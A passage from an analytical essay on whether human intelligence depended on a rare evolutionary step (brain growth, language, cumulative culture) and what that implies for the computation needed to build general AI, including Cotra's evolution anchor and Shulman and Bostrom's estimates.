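The leap may also be partly an illusion. American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* rejects the division of early *Homo sapiens* into those who were "behaviorally modern" and those who were not. Stibbard-Hawkes (2025), in *Hominin cognition*, studied the belongings of three groups of living African foragers and found that these belongings would leave archaeologists little evidence of symbols or complex technology. The foragers have the same minds as everyone else, so a lack of surviving symbols is weak evidence that early humans could not think symbolically.

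Walking upright, toolmaking, larger brains and fire came at widely separated times, which doesn't look like the result of one sudden change. Yet technology changed slowly for most of the last 3 million years, even as brains grew, and then much faster. Earlier dates for beads and pigments shrink the gap between modern skulls and modern behaviour, but they do little to explain this acceleration. Either the ability to build quickly on earlier inventions came late, or it had long existed and needed larger populations or accumulated knowledge before it had much effect. The timing of the major steps in life's history leaves room for one hard step on the human branch, and this ability, if it came late, is a candidate.

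### Helpless infants and intelligent parents

Brain growth that speeds up over time suggests feedback, in which a larger brain increases the advantage of a still larger one. Piantadosi and Kidd (2016) propose one such process in *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants*. Babies with large heads have to be born early to survive birth. Babies born early are more helpless, and more intelligent parents are better at keeping them alive. These parents also have larger brains, which their children inherit, so the cycle repeats.

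In their model, the chance of surviving birth falls steeply once a baby's head radius exceeds about 5.5 centimetres. The chance of surviving childhood is

e^(−Mγ/I)

where M is the number of months from birth to maturity, I is the parents' intelligence, and γ sets the level of danger. Doubling the parents' intelligence halves the child's risk of death per month. The model treats a child as mature when its head is nearly full-sized, about 20 months after conception, which is much too early for real humans. With γ = 0.4 and intelligence set equal to head radius, the formulas give these chances of reaching maturity:

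| Adult head radius | Born 9 months after conception | Born 15 months after conception |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 cm | 36 percent | 54 percent |
| 8.4 cm | 52 percent | 7 percent |

Small-headed animals do better with late births and large-headed animals with early ones. Piantadosi and Kidd simulated populations of 1,000 individuals for 100 generations from various starting points. Populations that began with large enough brains and early enough births evolved towards ever larger brains and earlier births, and the others tended towards smaller brains and later births. Closely related lineages could therefore end up very different if they started on opposite sides of the threshold between these two outcomes. Egg-laying animals could not enter the cycle of larger brains and earlier births, because the skull can keep growing after the egg leaves the mother. This might help to explain why no bird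 reached human-level intelligence.

To test whether caring for infants led to greater intelligence, Piantadosi and Kidd compared 23 groups of primates and found that those that wean their young later tend to score higher on measures of intelligence. The relationship remained after they allowed for shared ancestry. But it doesn't show that infant care was the cause, since more intelligent animals may take longer to mature.

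*Thank Your Intelligent Mother for Your Big Brain* (Dunsworth, 2016), a commentary published with the model, raises several problems with it. Human pregnancy is longer, not shorter, than expected for a primate of our size, and people in traditional societies wean children at about two and a half to three years, which is early for an ape of our size. The limit on a baby's brain may be the energy its mother can supply rather than the width of her pelvis. Chimpanzees are born with only about 40 percent of their adult brain size, although their heads fit easily through the birth canal. These objections are serious for the details of the model but less so for the general idea of feedback, because human children remain dependent for many years after weaning.

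The model also doesn't explain how our ancestors reached the threshold. Piantadosi and Kidd suggest that changes in the environment may have pushed them there. If such changes were common, runaway brain growth should be fairly likely in large-brained mammals. If reaching the threshold took a rare combination of circumstances, the growth that followed could have been steady and fast even though it would begin on few planets.

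## Language and cumulative culture as candidates for the rare step

Technology began to change quickly only after human brains had reached modern size. Language might explain this, and so might cumulative culture, which is knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one person could invent. Some linguists trace language to a single mutation, which would put a leap at the end of human evolution. Several researchers who study culture think modest improvements in learning from other people were enough.

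### The case for a single mutation

In *Why Only Us* (2016), Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky propose that one mutation gave one person a mental operation called Merge. Merge combines two units into a set, which can then be a unit in a larger set. "The" and "book" become {the, book}, and adding "bought" gives {bought, {the, book}}. Because this can be repeated without limit, a finite vocabulary yields an unlimited number of structures. Berwick and Chomsky regard Merge as the core of language and think it first benefited private thought. *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, a 2014 paper they wrote with two colleagues, likewise holds that the evolution of communication can't explain syntax.

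Berwick and Chomsky give two arguments for a single mutation. The first is that an unlimited operation has no halfway stage, because adding small steps to a limited system would never make it unlimited. The second is that there was too little time for several mutations to arise and spread. All living peoples have language, so it must have existed before modern humans spread out of Africa, which on Berwick and Chomsky's dates leaves about 100,000 years.

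Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, answer the first argument by pointing out that an operation can be simple to describe but complicated to build. Merge takes one line to define, but a brain needs circuits to carry it out, and many genes affect how those circuits grow. Half-walking on two legs is also hard to imagine, yet nobody concludes that upright walking came from one mutation. They know of no case in which a single mutation produced a new behaviour.

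They also argue that Merge has separable parts. In "the cat the dog chased escaped", the link between "dog" and "chased" is nested inside the link between "cat" and "escaped". Swiss German also allows links that cross, as in its version of "we helped Hans paint the house", which has the order "Hans, house, helped, paint". Crossed links require more memory than nested ones, so the ability to cross links could have evolved thousands of years apart from the ability to nest them, and nesting might be older than our species.

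Even so, the first of these steps could have been a leap. The Avida experiment with digital organisms provides a better reply. The organisms' hardest function, EQU, was also all or nothing, but 34 of the 35 instructions it needed were in place before it worked. Merge could have appeared just as suddenly once its parts had evolved for other uses. Merge can also produce unlimited structure only in principle, because memory limits how much structure anyone can handle, and memory can improve gradually.

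### The odds of one large mutation

De Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020) checked the argument about time in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*. They accepted Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions and calculated the chance that a mutation occurs separately from the chance that it then spreads. They put the breeding population at no more than about 15,000 and used 1,500, a typical size for a hunter-gatherer language group, in their main simulation.

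Large beneficial mutations are more likely to spread than small ones, but much less likely to occur. By de Boer and colleagues' formula, a mutation that doubles the number of offspring has about a 49 percent chance of spreading from one carrier to the whole population, while one that adds 1 percent has about a 1 percent chance. In their model, the chance that a beneficial mutation raises the number of offspring by at least a fraction s is e^(−αs). Estimates of α from virus data range from 37 to 53, and they used 30 to avoid biasing the result against large mutations. With that value, the chance that a beneficial mutation at least doubles the number of offspring is e^−30, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

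Combining the two parts gives the chance that a mutation which does spread is at least a given size:

| Increase in offspring from one mutation | Chance that a successful mutation is at least this large |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1 in 5 |
| 30 percent | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 percent | 1 in 300,000 |
| 100 percent | 1 in 700 billion |

De Boer and colleagues then added up random successful mutations until the total gain reached 100 percent. Their formula implies an average of about 16 mutations. Almost every run included at least one mutation with an effect of 10 to 40 percent, so the typical path combined many small steps with a few fairly large ones. Several mutations can also spread at the same time, so the short period is not evidence that there was only one.

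The result depends heavily on how useful Merge was. If it raised the number of offspring by only 10 percent, a single mutation of that size would be unremarkable. The model also assumes that smaller improvements existed and that their benefits added up, which Berwick and Chomsky deny. It therefore defeats their argument about time but not their argument about intermediate stages. If they were right that Merge had no useful intermediates and also gave an enormous advantage, these odds would make human language a freak event, and the selection effect could hide how unlikely it was.

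### A code and its interpreter

The odds of spreading fall sharply if an ability is useful only when other individuals have it too. The first person to use a word gains nothing from it unless somebody understands. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, by Mikhail Prokopenko and colleagues, turns this difficulty into a general theory. In this theory, the genetic code and symbolic language were structural bottlenecks because each needed a code and an interpreter that depended on each other. A transition counts as such a bottleneck only if it meets three conditions:

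| Condition | Genetic code | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic encoding: symbols stand for something else | Triplets of DNA letters stand for amino acids | Words stand for things by convention |
| Interpretive machinery: something turns the symbols into results | The cell's machinery reads the triplets and builds proteins | Listeners use shared grammar and meanings |
| Recursive closure: the coded information helps to specify or maintain the interpreter | Genes encode the machinery that reads them | Language guides the teaching and shared behaviour that keep it in use |

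Prokopenko and colleagues write this as a pair of equations, I = f(C) and C = g(I). The code C specifies the interpreter I, which helps build the organism that preserves and copies C. Evolution has to find a pair that satisfies both equations at once. Honeybees come close with the dance they use to tell nestmates where food is, but they can't embed one message in another or build up a stock of new symbols over generations. Other changes, such as the origin of complex cells, may have been difficult for different reasons.

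The third condition fits genes much better than language. Genes encode the machinery that translates them, but language depends on a brain built mostly by genes. Listeners can also exist before a code does. Klinedinst (2025), in *Compositionality in human and animal communication*, notes evidence that many unrelated species learn from experience what each other's calls mean. An early speaker could have relied on listeners' general ability to guess meanings, so the code and its interpreter did not have to begin together.

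### The game-theoretic model

Prokopenko and colleagues combine two games to explain why such a transition might fail. In a signalling game, speakers and listeners do well if they settle on the same meanings with little effort. In the Stag Hunt, hunters do best by catching a stag together, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and hunting a stag alone brings nothing. If a partner joins the stag hunt with probability x, joining is worth 4x on average, which beats the hare only when x is above 3/4. A population therefore moves towards full cooperation if more than 3/4 of its members cooperate, and towards none if fewer do.

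The games affect each other. Clear signals make partners more reliable, and successful hunts make signals worth learning. A breakdown in one game can cause a breakdown in the other. Prokopenko and colleagues cite a scenario in which early *Homo erectus* lived partly by scavenging large carcasses. An individual who found a carcass had to tell others about something they could not see, recruit them, and then work with them.

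They suggest that the combined system has a saddle point, a state that populations approach from some directions but veer away from in others. Only a narrow range of paths leads through it, and lineages that miss those paths may settle into a stable way of life without language.

The Stag Hunt's two stable outcomes are standard game theory. It is conjecture that the real transitions had saddle points, that the paths through them were narrow, and that this explains why we see no other civilisations. Prokopenko and colleagues do not simulate the evolutionary history or estimate its odds, and they acknowledge that they may be generalising from the only history we know.

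A threshold like this need not be hard to cross, because small groups can cross it by luck. If each member of a group of eight starts out hunting stags with probability 1/2, there is a 3.5 percent chance that at least seven will hunt stags, enough to pass the threshold in the example. In a group of 80, the chance of passing it is below 1 in 100,000. Our ancestors lived in many small groups over thousands of generations, so crossing would be very unlikely only if failure were usually permanent or the real threshold were much higher.

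### Combined calls in bonobos

If animals already combine signals to make new meanings, less of language remains to be explained by a late leap. Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, looked for such combinations in wild bonobos. For eight months, observers recorded some 300 features of the situation whenever a bonobo called, including what the caller was doing and what happened over the next two minutes (Harvard University, *Turns out, bonobos ‘talk’ a lot like humans*, 2025). The researchers then used a statistical method to map the calls by meaning, placing those used in similar situations close together.

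The researchers reported that some pairs of bonobo calls had a meaning beyond the combined meanings of the two calls. A peep (roughly "I would like to") followed by a whistle (roughly "let's stay together") seemed to mark tense social situations. Townsend infers in the University of Zurich's *Bonobos combine calls* that our ancestors used such combinations extensively at least 7 million years ago.

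Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026), in *Structure without semantics*, found serious problems with the statistics. The data covered 30 bonobos and 735 calls, but each of the 19 combinations occurred only 5 to 18 times. When they ran the original analysis on random data with no link between calls and situations, it gave a significant result in 34.5 percent of 10,000 simulations, against the 5 percent expected. When they kept the gaps in the original data, the figure rose to 84.3 percent. They then shuffled the labels on the real calls, and 26 percent of the shuffled sets separated the call types at least as well as the true labels did.

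These results remove most of the support for the original claim, but they don't show that bonobo combinations lack meaning. The shuffling test detected no difference in meaning among the call types as a whole, even though they include the single calls. The test may have been too weak because it used hundreds of features, many of them probably irrelevant.

Klinedinst also objects that, even if the statistics were sound, bonobos might have learned the meaning of each pair as a unit. People who know "bad dancer" and learn the new word "mopper" immediately understand "bad mopper", so they must be using a rule. The 2025 study identified no rule that held across the bonobos' pairs. By contrast, *Utterance evolution*, a 2026 review, credits great apes with most of the capacities that a complex combinatorial system needs. Neither side reports anything like unlimited embedding in apes.

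### How small gains in learning can accumulate

According to the cultural account, the large change was in what people know. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues introduced the term "cumulative culture" in 1993, and researchers describe its mechanism as a ratchet. People copy a useful invention well enough to keep it, so the next generation can improve on it instead of starting again.

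A small improvement in copying can greatly increase the number of skills a group has. Suppose each generation passes on a fraction f of the group's skills and adds one new skill. The number of skills settles at 1/(1 − f), which is 10 if the group keeps 90 percent, 100 if it keeps 99 percent, and 1,000 if it keeps 99.9 percent.

If existing skills also help people to invent new ones, there is a true threshold between losing skills and accumulating them. Suppose new inventions in each generation equal 2 percent of a group's current skills. A group that keeps 97 percent of its skills then loses 1 percent of them per generation, while one that keeps 98.5 percent gains 0.5 percent. After 1,000 generations, or roughly 25,000 years, the second group has almost 150 times as many skills as it started with, without any further change in its members' brains. Real cultures are far messier, but achievements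 could leap in this way with very little biological change.

Some evidence suggests that language and population size affect how culture accumulates. In laboratory studies, people in a chain have each tried to improve a paper aeroplane or basket before passing it on. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reports that improvements build up more readily with teaching or language and in larger or partly connected groups, and that people can improve a design without understanding why it works. Pacific islands with larger populations had more sophisticated fishing tools. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites Tasmania as an example of the reverse, where population changes are thought to have led people to lose complex tools.

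In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich points to European explorers stranded in the Arctic or Australia. They often could not find food or make suitable clothes in places where local people had lived comfortably for thousands of years. This is good evidence that individual intelligence is not enough for survival, though it doesn't show that an ape could use the same knowledge if taught.

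Henrich argues that culture and genes have shaped each other for more than a million years, and that the need to store cultural knowledge drove the growth of the brain. In his account, language also developed gradually, from a few gestures to larger sets of symbols and then to rules for combining them. Each improvement made it easier to pass on knowledge, and no step in this account has to be a leap.

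### Animals that learn what they do not invent

Researchers once thought that only humans could learn from others what they could not work out alone. Two experiments published in 2024 challenge this.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a kind of vending machine. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in, and let the drawer close. Nobody managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups, and over the next two months 14 others learned the skill, each after watching at least nine successes. The more successes a chimpanzee had watched, the sooner it tended to learn. The experiment could not show whether the chimpanzees copied the actions themselves or learned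 something simpler, such as which objects mattered.

In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) used a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, without reward, before it could push a red tab to reach sugar water. Three colonies without a demonstrator had access to closed boxes for 36 to 72 hours, and no bee opened one. The demonstrators had learned the first step only because the researchers temporarily rewarded it. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence after at most about 13 hours alongside a demonstrator.

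All five learners had demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees paired with demonstrators that made two separate pushes succeeded. This pattern would occur about 8 percent of the time if technique made no difference, so it only suggests that technique matters. But a bee that follows close behind a squeezing demonstrator makes much the same movements itself, so it may not need to imitate anything.

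The ability to learn from others what one could not invent alone is therefore probably not the rare step, at least for simple tasks. But in the 2023 study *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, four chimpanzees failed to acquire the skill under six different conditions of social learning. Bumblebees also have little chance to accumulate culture, because in temperate regions a colony rarely outlives one generation, and the surviving young queens may have learned nothing from experienced workers.

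### Culture without a ceiling

In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) conclude that cultural accumulation is not unique to humans. Humpback whale songs grow more complex as they spread, and young leafcutter ant queens carry fungus from their mother's nest to start new gardens, a practice so old that the fungus now differs genetically from its wild relatives. They also compare human culture with forms of biological inheritance outside the DNA sequence. They argue that in animals all these systems eventually reach a limit and stop developing, while human culture can keep going.

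In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan suggests that human culture differs from other animals' cultures because of how people plan. Making breakfast, for example, involves the goals of getting the equipment, cooking and serving, each with its own ordered steps. Other animals may struggle to imagine long sequences or goals within goals, which would limit what their cultures can contain.

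This is close to Merge, since both involve structures inside structures, but it could depend on a difference of degree. An animal that carries out each step of a plan correctly 90 percent of the time will complete a 20-step plan about 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will succeed about 82 percent of the time. A gradual improvement in memory or attention could thus make long procedures worth teaching for the first time. Morgan and Feldman offer their account of planning as a hypothesis, and nobody has shown that human planning developed this way.

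### Whether a cultural threshold is a rare event

The large consequences of crossing a cultural threshold don't show that crossing it was unlikely, just as with the changes in nervous systems. Cultural thresholds also depend on more than biology. A sudden change in the archaeological record may have happened because groups became larger or better connected, in which case it is weak evidence about how brains evolved.

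The crossing may have been difficult, because cumulative culture is rare even though its advantages are so great that many species might be expected to have it. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes work by Denton and colleagues, who suggest that this rarity may reflect several separate barriers. However, a path with several barriers can still be gradual if getting past each one is useful. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, propose such a path from an ape-like life to that of hunter-gatherers. In their account, cooperation with unrelated people and movement between camps created networks in which better teaching and copying brought benefits.

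The other great apes provide only weak evidence about how rare the step is. Suppose that three lineages (chimpanzees and bonobos, gorillas, and orangutans) have each been near the threshold for the past 6 million years, or 18 million years in total. If such a lineage crosses once every 20 million years on average, the chance that none of them would have crossed is e^(−18/20), or about 41 percent. If it crosses once every 20 billion years, the chance is almost 100 percent. That none crossed therefore favours the longer wait by a factor of only about 2.5.

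Groups that fall short of a cultural threshold usually get another chance. Losing a skill need not impair people's ability to learn it again, and a neighbouring group may still have it. So the final crossing does not seem as improbable as Hard Intelligence would require. An improbable event could more easily lie further back, in whatever produced an animal with skilled hands, a long childhood and enough social learning to come near the threshold.

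## What each answer implies for the difficulty and cost of general AI

Even if general intelligence evolves on almost no planet, engineers could still find it easy to build, depending on why it is so rare. Intermediate steps that reduce fitness may block its evolution, selection for intelligence may be weak, few planets may have suitable environments, or few designs may be capable of general intelligence. Only the last of these bears directly on how hard AI is to build.

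### Which causes of rarity affect engineers

Engineers can often cross a fitness valley because they can keep working on a machine that does nothing useful yet. In the Avida experiment, EQU never evolved without rewards for simpler functions, but the researchers could write a program for it themselves. Many valleys in brain evolution may also be unrelated to thinking. For example, a larger brain may lower fitness by making birth more dangerous, a problem computers don't have. But engineers still face a valley if they rely on small automatic improvements, as most machine learning does, and the unfinished design scores no better on their tests.

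Weak selection is easier to avoid, because engineers can reward problem-solving and nothing else. Shulman and Bostrom add that engineers can arrange tests in order of difficulty, so that each small improvement is rewarded. This could save a lot of time, since a useful change that spreads slowly also delays every later change that builds on it. But engineers need a good test of general intelligence before they can select for it, and a program may learn to pass a test without becoming generally intelligent.

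Unsuitable environments, such as air with too little oxygen for large animals, are mostly irrelevant to AI. The environment could still matter as a source of experience. If general intelligence evolves only in animals with skilled hands and complicated social lives, engineers might have to supply a substitute for that experience, such as simulated worlds or records of human life. This would cost money but would not depend on luck.

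If few designs work, engineers who start from scratch must find one of those few, just as evolution had to. But evolution's record is evidence only about the designs that mutation can reach from a worm's nervous system. Workable designs may be rare among those but common among the designs that people can build.

### Leaps, small gains and the size of the design

The difficulty for engineers also depends on how complicated the design is, whether evolution reached it by a leap or in small steps:

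| How evolution got there | Size of the design | Engineers starting from scratch | Engineers who can study a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare leap | Small | May never find it without a good idea | Can copy it easily once they understand it |
| One rare leap | Large | Almost no chance | Must copy a great deal of detail |
| Many easy gains | Small | Should find it fairly easily | Can copy it easily |
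| Many easy gains | Large | Can find each part, but at a high total cost | Can skip some of the search |

A leap by pure luck can't add much to a design. A design's size in bits is the number of yes-or-no choices needed to specify it, and a random try gets all of k bits right with a probability of 1 in 2^k. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. Suppose each of 10^40 creatures on a planet is one random try, and that only one planet in 10^1000 succeeds, as in Hard Intelligence. The chance per try is then 1 in 10^1040, which is the chance of guessing about 3,450 bits, or 430 characters of plain text. Engineers might never find those bits by blind search, but if they recognised them in a brain, they could copy them almost at once.

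The same arithmetic counts against a single leap to a complicated design. A leap that happens about once among the 10^24 or so planets of the observable universe could get only about 210 bits, or 27 characters, right by luck. The odds of getting a whole megabyte right by luck are worse than 1 in 10^2,400,000. These figures assume that only one exact design works. If many variants work equally well, less has to be right by luck. In a more plausible kind of leap, a small final change produces a complicated design by bringing together parts that had evolved for other reasons, as happened with EQU and citrate use.

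*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post, nevertheless argues that evolution leapt to a complex design. It conjectures that the work of finding an intelligent program grows exponentially with the program's length, and that evolution succeeded only by extreme luck in an infinite universe. In this account, a chimpanzee-like ancestor had an "easy" module, which selection could improve, and a crude substitute for a "hard" one. The hard module then appeared by accident, and selection quickly adapted the easy module to it. If so, engineers could not design a hard module and would have to take it from the human brain. They could improve only the easy one.

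Commenters on the post object that a problem can require exponential work in general and still be manageable at the size that matters. They also ask why the argument would not rule out programs that play chess or recognise objects. The author replies that those programs solve only narrow problems. This is fair, but the central conjecture has no proof. Cell counts also suggest that the human brain is mostly an enlarged primate brain, which gives little support to the idea of a large new module.

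If intelligence evolved through many easy gains, engineers have no lucky accident to reproduce, but they could still need a very large amount of computation. Suppose the brain's design consists of a million useful changes, engineers can find each one by testing 1,000 variants, and each test requires a simulated brain to learn for as long as a person takes to reach full productivity. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations from birth to age 32. The billion tests would then take 10^33 operations.

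Cotra's report estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution. One estimate starts from the human genome, which contains about 750 megabytes of information. This is an upper limit on how much design people inherit through their DNA, and only part of it concerns the brain. If an AI system had one adjustable number, or parameter, for each byte, and learned from tasks lasting about five years each, training would take roughly 3 × 10^33 operations. Cotra doubts that researchers could soon build such a compact system, because it would need millions of operations per parameter at each step, while ordinary neural networks use 1 to 100.

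Many gains can also require little new design if most of them add more of what is already there. Two extra rounds of division among the cells that produce neurons would more than account for the larger human cortex. The equivalent change in a computer program might be to increase one number that sets a network's size, although the larger network would cost more to run.

Robin Hanson expects the design to be large. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he describes intelligence as a collection of many tools, none of them fully general, and compares it to organisms and industrial economies, which improve through lots of little things. He expected human-level AI to take at least another century. Progress since then has made that forecast much less plausible, but it shows how someone can believe in gradual evolution and still expect AI to be difficult.

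### The cost of repeating evolution on a computer

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power engineers would need to simulate all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. They assigned 100,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly has, to each of the world's 10^19 insects, which makes 10^24 neurons. They then multiplied by ten to cover other animals. The simulation had to run through a billion years in one year, so it had to work a billion times faster than life. The remaining number is the cost of simulating one neuron, which depends on the level of detail:

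| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron per simulated second | Operations per second for a one-year run | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated together | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple separate neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neurons with many simulated parts | About 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

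Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end seems to be a thousand times too low. With 10^25 neurons and a billionfold speed-up, even one operation per neuron per second requires 10^34 operations per second. To get 10^31, simulating a neuron would have to take a thousandth of an operation per second, which is far less than any model they describe requires.

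The correction strengthens their conclusion that a century of hardware progress would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, supercomputers would reach 10^31 in about 100 years and 10^34 in about 120.

Cotra's evolution anchor is close to the corrected lower end. It estimates the computation needed for general AI from the neural computation done over evolutionary history. Cotra assumes the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does the equivalent of about 10^4 operations per second. With 10^21 such animals alive at any time, and about 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, the total is 10^41 operations. The agreement is partly luck, since Cotra counts worms, Shulman and Bostrom count insects, and both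 estimates use very rough numbers.

The largest training runs of 2026 used about 10^27 operations. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly that many for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates 1.3 × 10^27 for the largest models of the year. But the largest known run listed by the research group Epoch AI is Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26.

| Estimate | Total operations | Multiple of a 10^27 training run |
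|---|---|---|
| One human brain to age 32 | 10^24 | One thousandth |
| The example of a million easy gains | 10^33 | 1 million |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10^41 | 100 trillion |
| Shulman and Bostrom's inputs, cheapest model | 3 × 10^41 | 300 trillion |
| Shulman and Bostrom's inputs, most detailed model | 4 × 10^51 | 4 trillion trillion |

By Cotra's figures, a training run of 10^27 operations equals about 100 seconds of the neural computation in evolutionary history. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, training runs would reach 10^41 operations in about 20 years, but spending can't keep growing fast enough for that long. Cotra estimated that a run of 10^23 operations cost about a million dollars in 2019. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^41 would cost 10^24 dollars, which is billions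 of times the world's annual output.

Most of this computation happened in very small animals, so engineers would need much less of it if they had to repeat only the human stage of evolution. Fewer than 10 million people lived at any one time before agriculture. Suppose 10 million had lived throughout the 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees, each with a brain that performed 10^15 operations per second, as Cotra assumes for modern humans. The human branch would have performed about 2 × 10^36 operations, or 1/50,000 of the evolution anchor. That is still 2 billion times the computation used in the largest training runs, and engineers would first need a system as capable as an ape.

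### How a low success rate raises the cost

These totals cover one run of evolution on one planet. If only one planet in 1,000 produces general intelligence, engineers would need 1,000 runs on average to get one success, which raises Cotra's figure from 10^41 to 10^44. A thousand runs would give only a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and a 95 percent chance would take about 3,000. Under Hard Intelligence, the expected number of runs is 10^1000, and no improvement in computers would make that many runs feasible. Ege Erdil raises this problem in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* and warns that it could make the whole estimate worthless.

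The factor of 1,000 applies only if most planets fail at a step the simulation has to reproduce. If 999 planets in 1,000 fail because they never build up enough oxygen, engineers can start the simulation with enough oxygen.

Longer runs can also be much more efficient than additional ones. The AI researcher John Schulman made this point in reply to Erdil, who then worked out what it meant for the hard-steps model. If there are n hard steps, doubling the length of a run makes success about 2ⁿ times as likely. Suppose a run of normal length succeeds once in 1,000 tries. With one hard step, a run would need to be about 700 times as long to have an even chance of success. With three equally hard steps, it would need to be about 14 times as long, and with six, about five times. In Erdil's own example, a normal run has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of success and there are ten hard steps, so the run would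 need to be only about 100 times as long. With one hard step and the same chance of success, it would need to be about 10²⁰ times as long.

Saved copies let an engineer recover from a permanent dead end, which extra time can't do for a lineage. In the earlier example of 100 small improvements, each with a 10 percent risk of a dead end, only one planet in about 38,000 completes the path. An engineer who saves a copy after each improvement, and returns to it after a failure, would need about 111 attempts. Even the path of 22,000 improvements, which succeeds on one planet in 10^1000, would take only about 24,000 attempts. However, the engineer has to recognise each dead end soon after reaching it, and a nervous system that can never lead to general intelligence might keep improving at ordinary tasks for a long time.

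Erdil also suggests that no correction may be needed if the relevant abilities evolved within the last few million years, because hard steps usually take much longer. This is too optimistic, since the dates leave room for one hard step on the human branch. But the correction is probably small for someone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption, which already makes very low success rates unlikely.

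### Whether the evolution anchor is too low or too high

The estimates by Cotra and by Shulman and Bostrom leave out the computation needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects several estimates of it. Running the game Minecraft for a billion years would take about 5 × 10^27 operations, and running a model of the Earth's atmosphere would take about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible compared with 10^41, but each figure is for a single world shared by all the animals. Minecraft uses 50 million times as many operations per second as a nematode's nervous system. If each of 10^21 worms needed its own copy of the game, the total would rise to about 5 × 10^48.

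Ahuja and Schmidt describe a blogger's estimate that simulating life and its surroundings atom by atom would take 10^60 operations. They think this is probably much too low for a realistic simulation at that scale. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that engineers would need such a detailed simulation, because an artificial environment could select for reasoning directly, while natural environments often select for quick reactions or good eyesight. That seems right, but nobody knows how simple an artificial environment could be and still produce general intelligence.

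Another approach estimates evolution's computation from energy instead of neuron counts. Erdil starts from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information, and the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. He makes large deductions for the inefficiency of living things and for energy that played no part in evolution, and arrives at about 10^45 operations over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replace the Landauer limit with the efficiency of the human brain and get about 6 × 10^40, close to Cotra's figure. But an energy budget limits only how much information nature could have processed. It doesn't limit the resources a simulation would need, because a computer may need far more energy to simulate a natural process than the process itself used.

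The main reason to think the anchor is too high is that natural selection is inefficient. Cotra points out that food and space determine how many animals live at once, so populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Luck also strongly affects which animals survive, while engineers could test more precisely for the abilities they want. Training AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 operations, equal to a hundredth of a second of evolution at Cotra's average rate. If engineers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals.

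Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether a better search would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation. A saving of 14 would bring Cotra's anchor down to the size of the largest training runs of 2026, while a saving of 5 would leave it a billion times larger than those runs. The argument from evolutionary algorithms therefore depends mainly on the size of the saving, which nobody knows how to estimate.

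Cotra also mentions computation that the evolution anchor leaves out. Cells processed information before true neurons existed, and in very small animals, the effects of DNA might take more computation to simulate than the nervous system. Ahuja and Schmidt report Jennifer Lin's related criticism that engineers would have to search a range of brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored, and that nobody knows how to specify that range. Cotra gave about a 10 percent chance that training transformative AI with 2020 methods would take more computation than the anchor allows, and considered 25 percent defensible.

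In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method but still finds it useful for setting limits on when AI might arrive. This is a sensible use of such uncertain numbers, but the evolution anchor is an upper limit only if the hardness premise is true. Otherwise, a single run of evolution would probably fail.

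### Whether apes and humans predict abrupt gains in AI

The human and chimpanzee lineages separated about 6 million years ago, roughly 1 percent of the time since the first neurons. Only the human lineage has since built cities and spacecraft. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky infers that modest changes to a brain can produce an enormous gain in ability, and that AI could improve just as abruptly. He and Hanson debated how suddenly advanced AI might appear, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published their exchange as a book in 2013.

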